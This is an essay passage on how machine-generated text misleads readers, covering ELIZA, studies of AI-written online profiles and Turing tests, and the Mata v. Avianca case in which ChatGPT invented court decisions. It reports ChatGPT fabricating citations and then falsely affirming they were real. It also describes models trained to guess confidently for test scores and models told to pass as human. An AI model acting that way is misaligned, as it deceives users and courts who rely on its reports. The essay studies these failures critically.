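Weizenbaum later wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, and that short exposure to it could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024). Others later called this the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as people's tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer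 has put together. One of his examples is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take as gratitude.

"Delusional" is a strong word for what the secretary did. She may have thought the program understood her, but she may also have wanted privacy because her employer was standing there while she typed about her life. People hide their diaries without believing the paper understands them. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has since criticised the story for treating the secretary as stupid when she may have needed somewhere to express her feelings.

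The rest of the record is also thin. Berry and Ciston looked for the secretary and for the "young lady" in the published conversation, whom later writers have often assumed to be the same person. They found several versions of the conversation, some corrected by hand. In a version from March 1965, the user types "He's right" to agree with her boyfriend that she is depressed. In the 1966 version, she types "It's true" and mentions her mother, who does not appear in the earlier version. Berry and Ciston suspect that Weizenbaum may have combined several conversations or several people. Running the old code can confirm ELIZA's replies, but not who typed the other half or what she believed.

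Weizenbaum's observations show that some people behaved as if ELIZA were human or understood them, but not how common this was. He did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after a conversation. Researchers have since run controlled tests of whether people can tell a machine from a person, but that is only one of the beliefs involved. The secretary could have correctly identified ELIZA as a machine in such a test and still have felt that it understood her.

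### Beliefs about ELIZA and beliefs about the world

ELIZA would not have told a user the capital of France. "What" is a keyword in the DOCTOR script, and the first reply to "What is the capital of France" is "Why do you ask". Most of ELIZA's other output was questions or the user's own words with the pronouns changed. The beliefs it encouraged were about the program itself, such as "it understands me" or "it is sorry for me".

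These beliefs can lead to others. The Open University's *A Very Brief History of AI* quotes a group of psychologists who suggested, shortly after ELIZA appeared, that a computer of this kind might treat several hundred patients an hour. They thought the program needed more work before clinical use. But seeing a program hold a conversation does not show whether it can help psychiatric patients.

ELIZA could also suggest things to a user about her own life. In the published conversation, a user says of her boyfriend, "He says I'm depressed much of the time." The rule for "I'm" discards everything before it, including "He says". Another rule matches the word "depressed", and the program replies, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", stating her boyfriend's opinion as fact. She agrees in her next line, though she may well have thought so already.

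The question about bullies could similarly have led the user to think that her boyfriend was a bully, though there is no evidence that it changed her mind. Weizenbaum supposed that a therapist of this type suggests new connections hoping to change what patients believe.

Weizenbaum soon replaced the original program with a version that could calculate. When a user asked it for the area of a ball, it checked whether it could treat the ball as a sphere, then gave a figure. It could therefore give people true beliefs about the world. Weizenbaum designed its script to reveal what the program lacked rather than hide it.

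### Whether the influence was Weizenbaum's

Someone who thinks influence requires intention can say that the intention behind ELIZA's influence was Weizenbaum's. He wrote the stock phrases, chose the therapist's role and, by his own account, made hiding the program's lack of understanding one of its main objectives. On this view, ELIZA is like a forged letter, which can mislead people only because a forger wrote it.

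Weizenbaum's 1962 article about a program that played a board game provides more evidence for this. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes his remark in it that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is "clearly setting out to fool some observers for some time". Weizenbaum proposed measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by how long they stayed fooled. He was mocking his field, and Shrager argues that he built ELIZA as a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret machines. But studying an illusion requires people who have it, and the experiments Weizenbaum proposed in 1966 included making subjects believe that a person in another room was typing the replies, then degrading the program until they stopped believing it.

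So Weizenbaum did intend some users to have an impression of being understood. He could intend this without having met most of them, just as a forger intends whoever receives his banknotes to think they are real without knowing who that will be. If a user sincerely came to believe that ELIZA understood her, Weizenbaum could count as having deceived her under the traditional definition, since he intended the impression and knew it was false. His instruction to pretend complicates this, because asking people to play along with an illusion differs from trying to make them believe it.

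Even then, Weizenbaum was not telling her, in Grice's sense, that the program understood her, because the illusion did not depend on her recognising his intention. It worked better if she did not think about him at all. In this respect his script resembles the handkerchief that someone leaves for a detective to find.

Weizenbaum did not intend many of ELIZA's other effects. He wrote a rule for "I'm", but he did not intend it to restate a boyfriend's opinion of a particular woman as fact. He wrote in 1967 that he had no plans to pursue therapeutic uses of the program, and he later loathed the idea of computerised psychotherapy that others took from it. If his account of being startled is accurate, he also did not expect users to become so emotionally involved. His intention explains why ELIZA existed, but that does not mean he intended everything people came to believe by using it.

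The program's effect on the user did not depend on its programmer's intention. The same script would have affected her in the same way if another programmer had written it only to test some software, without caring whether anyone felt understood. The same is true of Wheeler's accidental duplicate of a language model, which would affect readers as the original does.

But probably no one would have written that script without wanting it to seem like a therapist's conversation. ELIZA is therefore a poor example of influence with no intention behind it. It does show that a program can have many effects its designer did not intend. Trained systems can have even more, since their designers do not write the replies.

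A designer can also be responsible for effects he did not intend. Weizenbaum warned in 1966 that the illusion of understanding might lead people to credit a machine with judgment. Someone who knows of such a danger and still offers the program to the public can be at fault for what users come to believe, even if he would rather they didn't believe it.

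## Online self-descriptions written by machines

Unlike ELIZA, a language model learns to sound like a person from examples, so nobody has to decide what impression its words should make. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested how well readers can spot this imitation in the short self-descriptions people post online, which strangers rely on when deciding whether to date someone, hire them or stay in their home.

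### The profiles and their readers

Jakesch and colleagues collected tens of thousands of profiles from hosts renting out rooms on Airbnb, people looking for dates on OkCupid, and freelancers looking for work on Guru. They trained language models further on each collection and had them write new profiles of the same kind. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, for Airbnb and a version of GPT-3, released in 2020, for the other two sites. Neither was the largest version of its model, and both were old by the time the results came out. About 95% of the sentences in the new profiles did not appear in the collections, so the models were not simply copying.

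Of the 4,600 participants, 4,000 took part in three main experiments, one for each website. The researchers told them that an AI system had written some of the profiles. Each participant then rated 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-written, on a scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Participants identified the source correctly 51.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some OkCupid readers could earn a $3 bonus for getting at least 9 out of 12 right, and some Guru readers learned after every answer whether it was correct. Neither group did noticeably better than the rest.

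The readers were wary and rated only 53.8% of all the profiles as human. They suspected human-written profiles about as often as machine-written ones. The figures above therefore do not mean that readers believed a person had written the machine's profiles.

Some of the machine's profiles contained clues that a person hadn't written them. One that Jakesch and colleagues print, generated by GPT-2, describes a couple in Vermont who love "the snow that we get to ski during the summer". Participants on one of the two recruitment platforms spent a median of 14 seconds on each profile, so a reader could easily have missed this, but readers who took longer were no more accurate.

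### What readers took for human

The participants agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since their shared judgments were mostly no more accurate than guesses, Jakesch and colleagues inferred that they were relying on some of the same mistaken cues.

When the researchers asked participants to explain a judgment, 40% of the reasons concerned the profile's content. Many readers thought that details about family and life experience pointed to a human author. Others mentioned grammar or a warm tone. Readers disagreed about grammatical mistakes, which some blamed on a poor program and others on human error.

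People cannot always say what led them to a judgment, so Jakesch and colleagues also looked for features of the profiles that predicted readers' ratings. They checked whether the same features predicted whether a person or a machine had written the profile. Separate groups of readers had labelled each profile for nonsense, repetition and grammatical mistakes, and a computer counted most of the other features.

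| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was more typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | a machine | machines |
| Repetition | a machine | machines |
| Grammatical mistakes | a machine | people |
| Long words | a machine | people |
| Contractions, such as "I'm" | a person | machines |
| First-person pronouns | a person | neither |
| Family words | a person | neither |

Each of these features changed readers' judgments only a little. For example, a higher score for family words was associated with about 9% lower odds that a reader would suspect a machine. But the misleading cues were enough to cancel out the useful ones. Classifying a profile as machine-written whenever at least a third of its labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive would have been right 58.8% of the time. Labellers noticed these faults when asked about them directly, whereas readers trying to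 spot a machine also gave weight to other things.

### How a cue loses its value

Family talk is good evidence of a human author only if people mention their families more often than machines do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website has 100 profiles by people and 100 by machines, and that 60 of the human profiles mention family but only 20 of the machine ones do. A reader who sees family talk is looking at one of 80 profiles, of which people wrote 60, so the probability that a person wrote it is 75%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

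P(human | family talk) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

If a better model mentions family in 60 of its 100 profiles, the reader is looking at one of 120 profiles that mention family, half of them written by machines. The probability falls to 50%, the same as before she read anything. She also learns nothing from a profile without family talk, which would have lowered the probability to 33% under the old numbers.

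The human profiles have not changed, so the reader may have no reason to revise her rule. If she keeps using it, she will be 75% confident when she should be 50% confident. The size of this error depends on how common machine profiles are. If people write 90% of the profiles on the site, family talk used to raise the probability of a human author to about 96%, but now leaves it at 90%.

Machine-written dating profiles can mislead readers even if no one wants to fool them. A model trained on dating profiles learns how often people mention their families, because this helps it predict the next word. The profiles it writes then mention families at about the same rate. The better the model predicts, the less readers can rely on mentions of family to tell its profiles from those written by people.

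A cue can also come to indicate the opposite of what readers assume. If 90 of the 100 machine profiles mentioned family, a profile that did so would have a 40% chance of being human. In the experiments, readers took contractions as a sign of human writing, although they were more typical of the models.

Jakesch and colleagues had no older machine profiles for comparison, so they could not show that family talk had ever been a good cue. Text length is a better documented case. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by one response written by a person and one by a GPT model. GPT-4's responses tended to be longer than people's, and readers who treated greater length as a sign of a machine were usually right. GPT-5's responses were much closer to people's in length, and readers became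 worse at telling them apart. On a measure of sensitivity where 0 is guessing, their score fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to pick out the machine's response, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the person's.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a recognisable accent or dialect, since readers' cues may fail if machines write as people do. This would help readers recognise text from programs whose makers cooperated, but a fraudster would use a program without the accent.

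### Imitating people and selecting what passes for human

In the three main experiments, the language models imitated profiles, and nobody selected the results for their effect on readers. The researchers added this selection in three further experiments with 200 participants each. They used the ratings from the main experiments to build programs that predicted whether readers would think a human had written a profile. They then had the language models write many new profiles, kept the 20% that the programs scored highest, and drew 100 of these at random for each website.

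New readers rated 65.7% of the selected profiles as human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written and 51.6% of the machine's ordinary ones. The effect was largest for freelancers, where 71% of the selected profiles were rated human. One of these described a mother of three and grandmother of two in Iowa who loves to tell stories and says she is a master at nothing in particular. The profile contains plenty of first-person family talk, but a company would learn very little from it about whether to hire her. Jakesch and colleagues call the selected text "more human than human", which seems to credit the models with more than this example shows.

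In both sets of experiments, the language models produced text like the profiles in their training data. The difference came from the researchers, who kept the text that readers were likely to take for human. Passing for human became the function of the selected profiles because it was the reason they were selected. It was also a goal, which the researchers had and built into their selection procedure. When Jakesch and colleagues write that AI systems can manipulate people's judgments in this way, they attribute to the systems a choice that people made.

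Readers took about half of the ordinary machine-written profiles for human, so their mistakes did not depend on a goal. Selection raised that share by 14 percentage points. Anyone with enough ratings could make the same kind of selection and have a program carry out every step.

Recent Turing tests also depended on selection by researchers. In the version Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, which both claim to be human, and decides which one is. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 of these games with a five-minute limit. They instructed all of the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and told some to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

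With the character, the judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. Without it, they did so in only 36%, although the model had the same stated goal. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. GPT-4o, an older model, played without the character and won 21% of its games, about the same as a version of ELIZA (23%).

Giving a model the goal of passing for human was therefore not enough. The researchers had first tested five sets of instructions on seven models, and this character had worked best. Like the selected profiles, it reflected what people had already found convincing. The judges mostly made small talk, and when explaining their verdicts they cited the style of the messages and the flow of the conversation more often than knowledge or reasoning. Some took a typo as a sign that they were talking to a person.

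Five minutes is short, and the median game had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with games of 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, but ELIZA in only 17% (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The extra time seems to have helped judges detect ELIZA, but it wasn't enough for them to detect the newer programs.

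### How well readers do now

Most studies that ask people to identify machine-written text still find that people do little better than chance. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Of the 24 results on text, only two showed accuracy clearly above 50%. In seven of the studies, readers judging application statements, theses or scientific papers averaged 58% accuracy. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news from 1,054 participants, who rated human and machine text almost identically. Small models that anyone can download did as well as GPT-4o.

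The review probably somewhat understates how well readers recognise machine-written text. More than half of its studies of text had fewer than 25 judges, and Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges. In a study that small, even quite good readers' results would not have been clearly distinguishable from chance. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified the machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but results from two people are weak evidence about other readers.

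Experience with language models seems to help people recognise machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated? (2026)* cites a study in which people who used language models for writing every day were very good at recognising machine-written non-fiction and could point to the words that revealed its origin. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's responses. However, Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for frequent users in their Turing tests.

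Newer machine-written text still contains cues that most readers miss. Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to features such as length, typos and punctuation, and it distinguished GPT-4's responses from people's with 98% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5 was also much better than people at identifying its own responses. So although GPT-5 had become more like a human writer, people had difficulty largely because they didn't use the differences that remained.

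Newer models are not always harder to recognise than older ones. GPT-5 was easier to detect than small models from 2019 and 2020, partly because Zhao and colleagues' readers could compare two responses to the same story, while Jakesch and colleagues' readers judged each profile separately. The older models had also trained on the same collections of profiles that they were imitating. A general-purpose chatbot has its own style, which can make it recognisable unless someone asks it for a different one.

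Warnings also affect how well people detect machines. In one small study in Ramos's review, 85% of judgments were correct when participants knew in advance that they might be talking to a chatbot, but only 52% when nobody had told them. Jakesch and colleagues warned all their readers, whereas people browsing a real dating site usually get no warning. Hancock, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford HAI (*Was this written by a human or AI?*, 2023) that people trust by default. Someone who never wonders whether a machine wrote a profile will not look for the cues.

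### Whether readers have to be wrong about the author

Some readers are influenced by a program even when they know it is one, as Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have been. Researchers can test how much readers' beliefs about the author matter by showing people the same text with different author labels.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of these styles, such as a dream or Cockney speech. Then 556 participants compared Queneau's version with GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the correct names, and a third saw the names swapped.

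When the versions had no names attached, participants chose GPT-4's 55.3% of the time. The share fell to 47.8% when they knew which version was GPT-4's, and rose to 61.5% when they thought Queneau had written it. Changing the label on the same passages made a difference of 13.7 percentage points.

The human label named a celebrated writer, so participants may have been responding partly to his reputation rather than to human authorship. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only with language models as judges, which had shown a much larger bias than people in the original experiment.

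Labels also affect trust. Haverals and Martin cite experiments in which readers rated identical articles as less competent and less trustworthy when they were labeled as machine-written. They also cite experiments in which people found a language model's arguments less convincing once they knew the source. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted others less if they suspected them of using AI to write about themselves.

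These experiments measured what readers thought of a text or its author, not whether they believed what it said. Someone can rate an article about a bridge closure as untrustworthy and still take another route to work, or admire a passage without believing it. Even a rating of how convincing an argument is does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people's beliefs before and after they read the same text under different labels. Lower trust is some reason to expect a smaller change in belief, but we can't infer from it how much smaller the change would be, or whether it would disappear.

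Generated text can shape readers' beliefs about many facts even when they know a program wrote it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France already knows that a program is answering, so she would learn nothing new from an "AI-generated" label.

A profile is different because it is about its author. A reader can believe "I am a mother of three in Iowa" only if she thinks "I" refers to someone. If she learns that a model made up the profile and that nobody in Iowa matches it, she will stop believing in the children as well as the mother. The influence of such a description depends on her belief that a person is behind the words, which is part of what misleads her.

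A real person may be behind a self-description that a machine wrote. Stanford HAI mentions a survey in which 31% of adults had used AI in their dating profiles or planned to. Suppose an Airbnb host gives a model true facts about her family and spare room, checks the description it writes, and posts it. A guest who wrongly thinks she chose every word will still find the family and room as described. If nobody had supplied the facts, he could be wrong about whether the host exists as well as who chose the words.

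## Court cases that a chatbot invented

In 2023, two New York lawyers cited judicial decisions that no court had made. One of them had got the decisions from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and later testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised both men. His *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes the prompts, some of the replies and the lawyers' testimony, so we know unusually well how they came to rely on generated text.

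### What the lawyer asked for and what he got

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

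Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". It described the law in general terms and stated the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of decisions.

One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided by a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, in 2019. Its docket number and citation belonged to other cases, and it named three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court. The text starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to an Anish Varghese whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran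 Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

Some of the cases ChatGPT supplied were real, and Schwartz confirmed two of them in his firm's database. *Varghese* also cites real decisions on points they don't discuss. One decision it cites on bankruptcy is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct.

### How the error came out

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had checked the style but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written. It attached excerpts that ChatGPT had generated and attributed them to an unnamed "online database".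 In early May the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be penalised, and on 25 May Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it replied that they were real too. In May, Schwartz told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June, he said he had asked about *Varghese* only after the judge's order in May, when he already strongly suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. If the June account is correct, that answer didn't mislead him.

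Schwartz probably did believe in the cases at first, although he had an obvious motive to say that the program had fooled him. A lawyer who knew they were invented would expect his opponents to look them up. It is less clear how long he believed in them. He had searched for *Varghese*, perhaps even before the first filing, and failed to find it, but he testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel found that by the time of the April affidavit, Schwartz knew the case very probably did not exist and avoided confirming it. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions.

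### How often this happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had identified 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it misses inventions that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records.

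The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models, and Robert quotes him as saying that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

Invented citations have also reached court orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order cited an appeals decision that did not exist, after a law clerk used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from him.

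Researchers have also found invented references in scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimated that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a study that found fake references in one in 435 papers in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023. Yet UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not peer reviewed, which found that the newest models almost never invent them. Both findings can be true, because far more people now write with language models and many use older ones.

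### Why a citation persuades

The citation for *Varghese* was "925 F.3d 1339", which means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Nobody can work out those numbers from the parties' names. Until recently, anyone who wrote such a citation had almost always looked up the case or copied the reference from someone who had. Inventing one was also risky for a lawyer, since an opponent could expose it in a few minutes. So readers could reasonably take a citation as evidence that the case existed.

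A language model can produce a citation without anyone having looked up a case. Its training text contains many citations, so it learns that the name of a case usually precedes a volume, a series, a page, a court and a year. Schwartz said the cases had persuaded him because they had captions, judges from the correct courts, and detailed facts and analysis that "sounded authentic". These cues were no longer reliable, just as family talk can be an unreliable cue in online profiles. Unlike family talk, which is only a matter of style, a citation used to be evidence that somebody had done some work.

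Schwartz's wording probably contributed too. He asked the chatbot to "show me specific holdings", which presupposes that there are some. By Grice's maxim of quality, a cooperative person who knew of none would say so. Schwartz therefore had a reason to treat any cases it listed as evidence that such cases existed. But in the text that a model learns from, requests for cases are probably followed by cases much more often than by an admission that there aren't any.

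Once a citation is in a document, other people repeat it. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who had been his colleague for more than 25 years. Even the lawyers who later defended Schwartz and the firm listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why language models produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Part of their explanation concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the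 number of facts that appear once indicates how many similar facts do not appear at all. Like a birthday, the page on which a legal decision begins follows no pattern.

A model could still reply that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most of the widely used tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, guessing earns about 100 points and admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who choose between versions by their test scores will therefore favour versions that guess.

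Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At 75% confidence that comes to three points, so a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − 3(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this is 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6, so the model does better by abstaining. With p = 0.8, it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model does better by answering. The two options are equally good when p is 0.75.

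This explains a general tendency, but it does not establish why the chatbot invented *Varghese*. Schwartz's request also differs from a question about a birthday, because probably no such case existed and the right answer was to say so. Still, a model that has learned to supply an answer whenever one might earn a point is likely to do the same here.

If Kalai and colleagues are right, models guess confidently partly because doing so raises their test scores, so scoring well is a function of the guessing. Making Schwartz believe that *Varghese* was a real case is not one of its functions, because nobody had rewarded the program for misleading lawyers. His false belief was a side effect of training the program to do well on tests.

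### Lying and bullshit

Rehak (2025) writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that "current AI systems can neither lie nor con." A liar has to know the truth and deliberately depart from it, and a con artist has to know who he is to pretend to be someone else. Rehak thinks that AI systems lack the necessary knowledge and motives, and that people should complain to the organisations that deploy them.

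Rehak is probably right about *Varghese*, since nothing in the court's order suggests that ChatGPT had a record that the case was fake and concealed it. But he goes too far in claiming that these systems lack even an internal state. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a second program to predict whether a sentence was true from a language model's internal numbers. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such programs often failed on sentences unlike those they had been trained on, such as sentences with "not" added. So the numbers may have tracked something other than truth.

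Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, prefer the word "bullshit". They take it from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote that a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is a speaker on the Fourth of July who praises the founding of the United States in grand terms. The speaker wants his audience to think he is a patriot and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

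Frankfurt's speaker intends to mislead his audience about his aims, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater call hard bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to imitate human writing and not to represent the world accurately. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, if a program whose function is to sound like someone who cares about the truth can count as having an intention. They object to "hallucination" because the word implies that the program is trying to perceive the world and failing.

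Schwartz used almost the same terms when he told the court that the program answered "without regard for the truth". But soft bullshit is such a broad notion that it might also cover a stopped clock, which is indifferent to the time. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that a clock doesn't produce utterances, but critics of generated text deny that a language model does either. Indifference also describes later models less well. If developers reward a model for correct answers and penalise it for wrong ones, its output will depend on the truth to some extent, whether or not the model cares about it.

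Hard bullshit requires an intention, and the only evidence that the chatbot had one is how its text sounds. LoDuca's filing is a better example of bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because he swore that a legal argument was true without reading any of the cases it relied on.

### Whether anyone asserted that the case existed

To assert something is to present it as true and become answerable for it. Butlin and Viebahn's *AI Assertion* (2025) sets two conditions for a program to do this. Its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, as they might blame or stop trusting a person who makes a false claim. A base model fails the first condition. A chatbot trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it fails the second.

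The sanctions in *Mata* support their view. Castel could fine the lawyers, and he took into account that publicity had already embarrassed them, but he had no comparable way to sanction ChatGPT. If enough users complain about a chatbot, its developer may retrain it, but the developer is then fixing a product, as a manufacturer might fix a faulty lock.

Monti (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*. In Habermas's view, a speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, appropriate and sincere, and others can challenge each claim. Monti argues that a chatbot cannot vouch for such claims, because it has no experience of the world, no social ties with the people it addresses and no feelings to be sincere about. When asked for its reasons, it can produce text that resembles reasons. The reply that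 *Varghese* was on Westlaw resembled what a person says after checking, but nothing in the record suggests that the program had checked.

Leighton is more willing to treat generated sentences as part of ordinary talk. In one of his examples, someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on paper, without meaning to tell anyone anything. A passer-by who finds the note can reasonably treat it as information about the weather. Leighton argues that chatbots' outputs likewise play a role in inquiry, because people can challenge and correct them. But when Schwartz challenged the chatbot, it gave him another false answer. The note is also useful only because people tend to write "It's raining" when it rains, and the *Varghese* citation had no such connection to a real case.

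Even if the program asserted nothing, a person or company might have asserted something through it. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) calls this proxy speech, in which law or convention makes someone else responsible for what a machine outputs. American federal courts have such a rule, Rule 11, under which a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in the law. LoDuca signed the filing and so vouched for the cases in it, although he had not read them and no court had decided them.

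The judges who removed the trial judge from the Mississippi case also seem to have had proxies in mind. They wrote that his court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. Dechert reports that the trial judge had called the errors clerical. The appeals court nevertheless held him responsible for the order, regardless of who or what had drafted it.

Proxy speech explains who vouched for *Varghese* in court, but not why Schwartz believed in it earlier, when he was alone with the program and nobody had yet adopted its words. OpenAI is the only plausible speaker, but a company's spokesman says what the company has authorised, at least in outline, and OpenAI had authorised no statement about airline law. It also warned on ChatGPT's opening screen that the program might produce incorrect information. A company that sold a chatbot for legal research would find it harder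 to deny that it stood behind the answers, and it might owe damages for false ones on other grounds. Schwartz, though, seems to have come to believe something that nobody had asserted.

### Trusting a speaker and trusting an instrument

When a colleague says that a case exists, she gives her word for it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that this is a special kind of reason for belief, because the speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. A thermometer can't take responsibility for its readings, so people trust it because it has been accurate before or because they know how it works. Schwartz mistakenly trusted the chatbot in both ways, as if it had given its word and as if it were a reliable instrument.

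Asking "Is Varghese a real case" makes sense if the source is a person. A colleague who hears the question can look the case up again, and knows that she will be in more trouble if she is wrong twice. The program produced its second answer in the same way as the first, so the answer added almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot says yes to this question for 98 of 100 real cases and for 95 of 100 invented ones. Someone who thought the chance that a case was real was 50% should raise it only to about 51% after a yes:

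0.98 × 0.5 / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

Schwartz made the other mistake by taking ChatGPT for a search engine. A search engine does not normally make up the documents it lists, so when he could not find *Varghese* elsewhere, he supposed that the other databases were incomplete. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he recalled thinking. He had never used the program before, so he could not judge its accuracy from experience. The two cases he had confirmed showed only that it sometimes supplied real cases.

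It is still safer to treat a chatbot as an instrument, as long as the user asks which tasks it is reliable for. It may summarise a treaty well but get page numbers wrong, and even its summaries need checking. According to ChatGPT's reply, the answer to Schwartz's question depended on the country where Mata sued, but courts have generally held that the Montreal Convention is meant to make time limits uniform.

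Some newer legal research tools search a database of real cases before they answer, which makes them more like the search engine Schwartz had imagined. They still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests, according to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Such tools can find a real decision and misdescribe it. A free lookup service from the Free Law Project shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to tell whether it supports the argument. Avianca's lawyers had no reason to trust Schwartz or his program, so they looked up the cases and read the few they could find.

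## Autocomplete that favours one side

Schwartz at least knew that something other than himself was answering his questions. An autocomplete tool instead suggests how to continue the sentence a person is typing, often in grey just after the cursor, and she can press a key to accept the suggestion. Many email programs and word processors now have such tools, and those that use language models can finish arguments as well as words. If the suggestions mostly favour one side of a question, she may end up writing for that side, and perhaps agreeing with it.

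### The 2023 experiment

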